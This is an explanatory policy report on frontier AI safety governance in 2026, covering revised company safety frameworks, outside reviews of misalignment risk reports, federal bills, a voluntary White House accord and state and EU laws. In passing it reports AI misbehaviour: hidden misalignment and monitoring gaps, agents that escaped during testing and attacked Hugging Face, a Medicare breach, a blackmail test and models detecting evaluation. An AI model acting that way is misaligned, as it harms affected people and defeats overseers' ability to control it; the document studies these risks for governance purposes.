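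Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, and regular risk reports with outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

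Anthropic's main reason was competition. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky's reason was the pressure to find that a model fell below the threshold, since finding otherwise would mean slowing down while rivals did not.

Both reasons fit the earlier example of two companies, in which the one that waits alone loses the most. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company that made it. If Anthropic would keep its promise only while rivals were cautious too, the promise offered little protection when the public most needed it.

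Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a company whose safety commitments reduced their returns. Other critics complained that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

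The argument continued in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic, along with the weaker document it wrote to comply with California's law. In his reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises and reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps that Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, such as its strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for state laws when regulation was politically unpopular.

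Those steps are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but version 3.0 suggests that a written promise can't make it do so when its managers don't want to.

Anthropic's changelog lists four more versions by 8 July. Between its February and August risk reports, the company also changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. These frequent revisions make it hard for outsiders to tell which promise was in force when Anthropic made a particular decision.

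### METR's reviews of the risk reports

The risk reports are now the main way for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic's models are safe enough. In the second, a 186-page report from August 2026, the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its conclusion from eight claims, which in plain terms are these:

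1. The models probably lack strong abilities to do harm secretly.
2. The misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations is also unlikely to do much harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in certain situations.
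6. They would be "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a hidden, general misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats that matter.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

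A low risk rating may soon stop applying if it depends on the model being unable to carry out a catastrophic plan. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model could carry out such a plan, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a more capable successor has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the plan, the risk rises to 2.5%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse.

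Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. That is reassuring for this review, but a veto is still a poor arrangement because the public would probably never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

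In May 2026, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier report, in which Anthropic had argued in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Even when an outside evaluator gets better access, readers may not be able to check its evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

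In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is the kind of close call Karnofsky had in mind.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing such claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. The November redactions show how hard that will be when the most useful evidence is also commercially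 valuable.

A company can also follow all its procedures and still become less safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from research on industrial and space disasters: an organisation gradually accepts a risky practice as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. One warning sign is treating past success as proof of safety. Anthropic's third claim relies partly on its experience with earlier models. That experience is evidence if the company searched those models carefully for problems, but it becomes less relevant as models grow more capable.

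### Ambiguity, evasion, breach and revision

Four kinds of failure appear in these cases, and each needs a different remedy.

| Failure | How it works | Case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The company picks the easier of two readings | OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | An outside body that settles the meaning before release |
| Evasion | The company describes the facts so that the rule seems not to apply | Google's evaluations of Deep Think | Access to records that show which model is running and how the company tested it |
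| Breach | The company does what the rule forbids | xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 | A penalty larger than the gain |
| Revision | The company removes the rule | Anthropic's promise to pause | Outside approval for any loosening |

Some of these labels are debatable. OpenAI's case was a breach if Mowshowitz and Adler are right about its wording. Google's case was not evasion if the update ran on the old model and the further tests were thorough. xAI might call its case ambiguity, but the limit, as Gallagher describes it, had no exception for coding models.

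Revision is the most open of the four because the company announces it, but it is also the hardest to punish. If a law fines companies only for breaking their own frameworks, a company can avoid the fine by deleting a rule before breaking it.

The table also leaves out accidents. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. As a result, it raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A safeguard can fail this way without anyone acting in bad faith. Regular outside tests of the filters might have revealed the gap, but no change to the policy's wording would have.

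### What the frameworks achieved

The frameworks were still useful because outsiders could check whether companies followed them. The Midas Project could identify xAI's violation because xAI had published both a limit and a score.

The frameworks also changed some practices inside the companies. Karnofsky regards Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) as a partial success of the original policy. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger of the company's models acting against it, as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and one by METR, which agreed that the risk was very low.

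By early 2026, outside assessment had spread beyond Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside these companies. When the same organisation reviews all four companies in the same month, it is harder for any one of them to argue that openness would put it at a disadvantage.

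Some of the resulting disclosures were embarrassing. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several from August, including one that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring. Critics might never have known about this without the report.

Lawmakers also borrowed from the frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. Companies had already shown that they could write down thresholds, test for them and publish the results, so legislators could require existing practices instead of inventing a new system.

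## Bills, a voluntary accord and emergency powers: how governments responded in 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026, although it had bills to vote on and company practices to copy. The Trump administration relied mainly on a voluntary accord with six companies. In June it also used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### Why companies volunteer before a law passes

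Companies sometimes adopt a voluntary measure to make a stricter law less likely, which is called forestalling. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how this works with pollution. In their model, people who want a law must first pay to organise and lobby for it. Companies can discourage them by voluntarily cutting pollution until a law would add too little to justify that cost.

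A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and voluntary action already provides v million. A campaign for the law costs c million and succeeds with probability q. Campaigning is worthwhile only if

q(100 − v) > c.

To prevent the campaign, companies therefore have to provide

v = 100 − c/q,

or nothing if that comes to zero or less.

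| Situation | Cost of a campaign | Chance of success | Voluntary action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | $30 million | 20% | None |
| After an alarming incident | $20 million | 50% | $60 million |
| After the same incident, with the president opposed to a law | $20 million | 25% | $20 million |

The model predicts that companies will offer more as the threat of a law grows, but only enough to make campaigning pointless. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the first prediction. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, and companies cut their toxic releases when that membership increased.

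The public can still gain from voluntary action. After the incident in the second row, it brings the public $60 million, while campaigning against companies that had done nothing would bring an average of $30 million after costs. Lyon argued in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that voluntary action is unlikely to harm the public, because people who find the companies' offer inadequate can still campaign for a law.

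That argument depends on companies keeping their promises. If they delivered less than half of the $60 million, the public would have done better to campaign. The argument also depends on a campaign being as easy later, but public attention to an incident usually fades. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later modeling paper, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

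People must also be able to tell a strong promise from a weak one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voters, environmental activists and government officials could do this. The researchers asked participants whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary action by companies and asked again. In some versions every company took part, and in others only half did. The promise was either substantial (packaging with 70% recycled content) or modest (30%).

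Malhotra (2019) reports that in simulations based on the answers, supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. This fell to 4% when the whole industry made the substantial promise, and to 16% when it made the modest one. Promises by only half the industry had little effect. A weak promise could therefore remove most of the demand for a law, provided that every company signed it. People may feel differently about AI than about packaging, but the result suggests that a long list of signatories can distract from a weak text.

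### The bills in Congress

Several proposals were already circulating when Jacob Coxon's resignation caused alarm in September. The main ones would have given the federal government different powers.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation programme | Take part in federal testing before deploying an advanced model | Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day | The sponsors pressed for a vote in September, but the bill has not become law |
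| Senators Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | The commerce secretary could request proof, and the government could block some releases | Talks stalled in late September |
| Senator Warner's bill | Give a safety board 45-day access to models | The safety board | A Republican objection blocked it |
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act | Meet national requirements for frontier models | Mainly the Department of Commerce, going by a June draft | The House left for its election recess without acting |

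Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, had the most developed bill. They told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill would make it illegal for a developer to deploy an advanced model without taking part in the programme.

The minimum fine is too small to enforce that alone. In the earlier example, releasing a model a week early was worth about $78 million to a company with Anthropic's October run rate, while seven days of minimum fines would cost $7 million. Actual fines could exceed the minimum, and a large company would hesitate to break an explicit ban openly. Still, a fine based on turnover would be a better deterrent.

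Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer whose model the government blocked could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could request proof of reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

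A duty of care doesn't become outdated when the technology changes. But "reasonable steps" is vague, and a company that chooses its own evidence may leave out its worst test results. The power to block a release would give the draft real force, as long as officials had their own evidence.

According to Stan, the senators' main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had also raised concerns publicly.

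*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". On the morning of 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan Senate talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait until after the election. He had already cancelled one in the summer to concentrate on child safety.

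Warner tried to bypass the committees by asking the Senate to pass his AI safety bill without a recorded vote. The Senate can do this if no senator objects, but a Republican did (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of Warner's less controversial bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

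The House had two bipartisan proposals, but Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not take up AI before its six-week recess. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked his opposition to the lack of consensus in Congress.

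Other bills, including Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill and one from Senator John Kennedy, focused on shutting systems down. A working switch would be useful if someone could see an agent misbehaving, but it would not have helped with the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered only weeks later. A shutdown rule therefore also needs a monitoring rule.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new term for AI, appeared on the same day as the report that the Senate talks had stalled. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

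1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The risks it should cover include hacking and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not get into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** Staff check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems they find.
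3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three groups and make sure that the company deals with any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the text does not commit anyone to supporting such a law.

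Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both companies had signed President Biden's commitments in 2023. No Chinese developer signed the accord.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

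| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say publicly which technical safety controls it plans, and when they will be ready | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check its compliance | January 2027 |

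Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply. An early start could help if the auditors point out gaps in the standards while the companies are still writing them. But an auditor who helps write a standard may later be reluctant to criticise it.

The five tests for a binding standard show how much the new dates changed.

| Test | The accord in September | After the dates of 3 December |
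|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | No, because each company decides which controls are enough | Only the deadlines are |
| Can outsiders verify it? | Partly, through an auditor the company hires | They can also check whether a company has met a deadline |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | No, because there is no penalty | No |
| Can the company rewrite it alone? | Yes | Yes, although missing a public deadline would be embarrassing |
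| Does it cover rivals too? | Only the six signatories | Only the six signatories |

The external audit improves on the 2023 commitments, which provided for outside testers but not for anyone to check a company's controls as a whole. The audit's value will depend on terms the accord leaves open. It sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. A company could hire a weak auditor on 31 December, receive a critical report a year later and keep it private without breaking the accord.

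The administration did not suggest that it would enforce the accord. When asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers about their promises.

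### Whether the accord forestalled a law

Some of what happened in September fits the forestalling model. The threat of a law was unusually high, and companies that had resisted outside checks agreed to them within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it. The text was also modest, and nearly all the leading US developers backed it, the combination that worked so well in the simulations by Malhotra and colleagues.

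But the Senate talks had stalled before anybody signed the accord, so it can't have caused them to stall. Trump and Johnson had opposed new rules two weeks earlier. When the president opposes a law, the model predicts that companies need to offer very little, and the accord did commit them to little.

The signatories also wanted different things. In the model, an industry would rather avoid a law, but Anthropic was asking for one. Basu reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president. People could therefore use the accord to campaign for a law or as an excuse not to pass one.

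Another of Lyon's observations fits better. He noted in *Regulation* that industries tend to regulate themselves when they fear a strong law, whereas US governments tend to set up voluntary programmes when political resistance makes a law impossible. For example, President Clinton turned to voluntary programmes on climate change in 1993 after Congress and industry defeated his energy tax. In 2026, much of the resistance came from the White House.

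Lyon also warned that such programmes make future laws harder to pass. If companies expect a mild voluntary programme whenever a bill fails, they have more reason to spend money defeating bills. So although the accord didn't stop a law in 2026, it could still help prevent one in 2027.

### Congress after the election

Cruz had said a markup might take place between the election and January, but no AI safety law had resulted by early December. On 7 December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard as something the midterms could bring. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

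The new Congress will be more favourable in some ways. Democrats will control the calendar in both houses, and Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan House committee on AI. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even if every member were present and every Democrat voted to override, the override would need votes from 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators.

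In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as an advantage because it should push Congress towards a light law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation. A mild law might be better than none if it created an inspectorate that later Congresses could strengthen, but it would be worse than none if it cancelled stronger state laws and put little in their place.

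### Export controls and unpublished rules

The government already had substantial power over AI companies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls let the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. A model available online has foreign users both abroad and inside the United States, which may be why restricting exports could take it off the market entirely.

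An executive order earlier that month had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat such a request as optional. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, concluded that the arrangement amounted to licensing in practice.

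In August, officials met the leading AI companies to clear up the confusion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the resulting framework was also voluntary and that the government kept it private, which annoyed smaller labs. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

This kind of coercion does well on two of the five tests, because losing a model is very expensive and the company can't rewrite the government's decision. But without published rules, outsiders can't tell what a developer has to do, whether it has done it, or whether officials treat its rivals the same way. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Even if officials acted purely for security reasons in June, the public had no standard for checking that.

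Secrecy also weakens companies' incentive to be careful. Suppose losing a model for a few weeks costs a company $200 million. If officials withdraw models from 20% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones, being careful saves nothing. If they use a known test and withdraw models from 2% of careful companies and 50% of careless ones, being careful saves a company $96 million on average, though the penalty is no harsher.

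Governments have good reasons to keep some details secret. Exact test questions about biological weapons could help somebody build a weapon, or help a developer train a model to pass the test. A government could still publish who decides, what kinds of danger count, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. The executive branch acted much faster than Congress, which would matter if a model posed an immediate danger. An emergency power can work alongside a standard, but it needs a time limit and a public explanation afterwards.

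LawAI, a legal research organisation, drew a similar lesson from what it called "last week's Fable incident", which was apparently the action against Anthropic. It wanted the government to address national security risks from advanced AI in a transparent, lawful and democratically legitimate way.

### Australia's response

Australia had no frontier developer, but it was affected by the Medicare breach that OpenAI disclosed. In December 2025, its government had chosen to rely mainly on existing laws instead of introducing mandatory rules for high-risk AI. After the disclosure, Prime Minister Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident completely unacceptable. By November 2026, the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

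Albanese had two advantages over the politicians in Washington. The victim was a public service that nearly every Australian uses, so he didn't need to persuade people that the problem was real. Stricter rules would also cost Australia less, because they would mainly affect foreign companies.

However, a country with a small market has less to bargain with. If a developer earned $20 billion a year and 2% of that came from Australia, the Australian market would be worth $400 million a year. The developer would probably accept a rule that cost it $10 million a year, but might leave the country over one that cost $500 million. Australia therefore has the best chance with demands that are cheap to meet, such as prompt notice to victims. Prompt notice would address Australia's main complaint, OpenAI's delay. The government would also have to make sure its own staff read such warnings promptly.

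### Two objections to acting now

Some critics argue that alarmed legislators make bad rules because they concentrate on the latest incident, write vague definitions and leave experts no time to find mistakes. Johnson made a related point when he said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the conclusions of an earlier House task force on AI. A detailed law passed in September 2026 might also have become obsolete within a year.

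This is a good argument against drafting a law in a week, but most of the main proposals were older than the alarm. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, and Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June 2026. Congress could also give a law an expiry date, so that members would have to review it when they were calmer. If Congress waits for calm before acting, it may lose interest before it passes anything. The government's emergency action against Anthropic also suggests that officials can make hasty decisions when there is no law.

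Others suspect that large developers want regulation because it keeps rivals out. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A compliance programme costing $50 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.06% of the revenue of one that earns $81 billion. Large companies can also afford to shape the details of the rules. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a full proposal for federal rules on 2 June 2026, in a week when Altman was meeting congressional leaders.

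In his post calling AI doom a hoax, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. The chemical company DuPont is a partial example. It was the world's leading producer of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, it volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. Governments then tightened the international rules from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out.

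DuPont gained more than any other company because it was ahead in developing alternatives. Yet Regulation concludes that the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition. A company's motive for supporting a rule is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't determine whether the rule is good.

Legislators can protect small companies by limiting a frontier AI law to the most capable models, as the Cruz–Klobuchar draft would. But a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply and escape the rules, so the limit should depend on what a model can do and not only on its developer's revenue. A public law also gives small companies a chance to object before it takes effect. The unpublished framework from August gave them much less chance to object, which makes private arrangements between the government and the largest developers a greater risk for regulatory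 capture than open legislation.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that important choices about AI should be made "through democratic processes". Legislators can test whether a developer means this by asking if it would accept a law's tightest restraints on it, such as a government power to block the developer's models.

### What states would lose under federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is known as preemption. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states demand more, as Amodei has proposed for most areas, or it can bar states from regulating the subject at all. AI companies are most interested in the second approach because it would give them one set of rules for the whole country.

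Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new wording by November. That attempt also failed. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order can put pressure on states, but it can't cancel their laws by itself.

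Preemption of state laws has since become part of the negotiations over safety legislation. The Cruz–Klobuchar draft would override state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft came soon after Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft's wording could override three state laws on frontier developers.

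In return, the draft would create federal duties for frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, and give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates models. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it in that form. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

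The case for a single national law is reasonable. States could end up with conflicting definitions and deadlines, and California's rules affect people in other states, who don't elect its legislators. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that states lack. But three state laws are a small burden for companies with billions in revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law.

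If federal law replaced those state laws, states could lose the power to enforce duties that developers already have, such as reporting serious incidents. The change might also weaken some lawsuits. Duball describes a case against OpenAI over Hugging Face that relies on a California law against computer fraud. The claimants also cite the state's frontier AI law to argue that an agent's autonomy is no excuse. A broadly worded federal law could remove that argument, while a narrow one could leave ordinary fraud and injury claims unaffected.

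OpenAI's proposal, which it calls "reverse federalism", would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. That would preserve many existing duties, but if it also stopped states from adding new ones, they would have to wait for Congress to respond to the next kind of incident. In 2026, Congress had still not responded almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

States would also lose bargaining power. AI companies want relief from state laws, so they have a reason to accept federal testing in exchange. If Congress granted that relief first, many companies would have less reason to support a federal safety law, and in the forestalling model they could offer less to prevent one. A safer bargain would start preemption only once federal inspectors were working and end it if Congress stopped funding them.

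## Laws that can be enforced: California, New York and the European Union

While Congress negotiated, California, New York and the European Union already had laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has enacted one too. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but some developers reported too little to protect the public. It therefore required every large developer to publish a framework and made breaking that framework a violation of state law.

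Since 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a developer that ignores its own framework, which previously risked mainly embarrassment. The state had first tried to pass a much stronger law.

### The bill that failed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the later bill, summarises what SB 1047 would have done:

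- Before training a model, the developer would have needed protection against hackers, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm.
- Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause such harm. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- An outside auditor would have checked whether the developer complied.
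- A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model.
- If a model caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

For a model trained with $1 billion worth of computing, those penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked three experts to lead a report on how the state should regulate frontier AI.

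### What changed in a year

Bommasani and colleagues published that report in June 2025. It endorsed no bill, but one section listed what had changed since the veto. Much of the list came from the developers' own tests:

- OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.
- OpenAI expected its models to cross its "high" risk threshold for biological threats in the near future.
- Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
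- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks.
- New research suggested that models could often tell when someone was testing them.

The evidence that reached California's legislators consisted largely of risk demonstrations, and none of it involved harm to anyone. The committee's analysis of SB 53 added more demonstrations, including the blackmail test from the Claude Opus 4 system card. Anthropic had published that card in May, and legislators were reading about the test by September. Few alarming results can be traced so clearly into a lawmaking process, although the citation doesn't prove that the test changed any votes.

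The politics had also changed. Anthropic supported SB 53, telling the committee that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would formalise what leading developers already did. It warned that without a law, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety programmes. The Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0. Several business groups still opposed it, and others opposed it unless the legislature amended it. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

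Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. By then the evidence had grown stronger, but the bill had also become far weaker. SB 53 did little to address his complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. It kept the same computing threshold and put the heaviest duties on companies with high revenue, although Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. But it did remove the strict standards he had objected to, which suggests that the concessions mattered at least as much as the test results.

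### What the legislature gave up

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The committee's list of changes gives a good idea of the price:

- The legislature dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- It raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
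- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department will instead make recommendations to the legislature each year.
- Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm.
- Assessments of the risks from models that a company uses internally became confidential.

Bommasani and colleagues had described their approach as "trust but verify", citing the tobacco and energy industries to show why outsiders need to check what companies say about risk. Dropping the audits removed much of that verification. Anthropic told the committee that disclosure requirements put the principle into practice, but someone still needs to check what a company publishes about its own conduct.

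The narrower definition of an incident mattered within a year. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and Wiener called the omission a mistake.

SB 1047 might have worked better, because its safeguards would have applied before training began, and OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them. But a requirement to take reasonable measures would not necessarily have made OpenAI turn on the monitoring it had left off. An auditor might have noticed that the monitoring was off, if one had examined that system before July.

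### The three laws compared

The table compares the two state laws with the European Union's AI Act. The EU column also covers the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU; safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
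| **What they must publish** | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of the training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where these help to reduce risk |
| **What they must send to the government** | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus details of ownership and contacts | Under the Code, the full safety framework and a safety report on each model |
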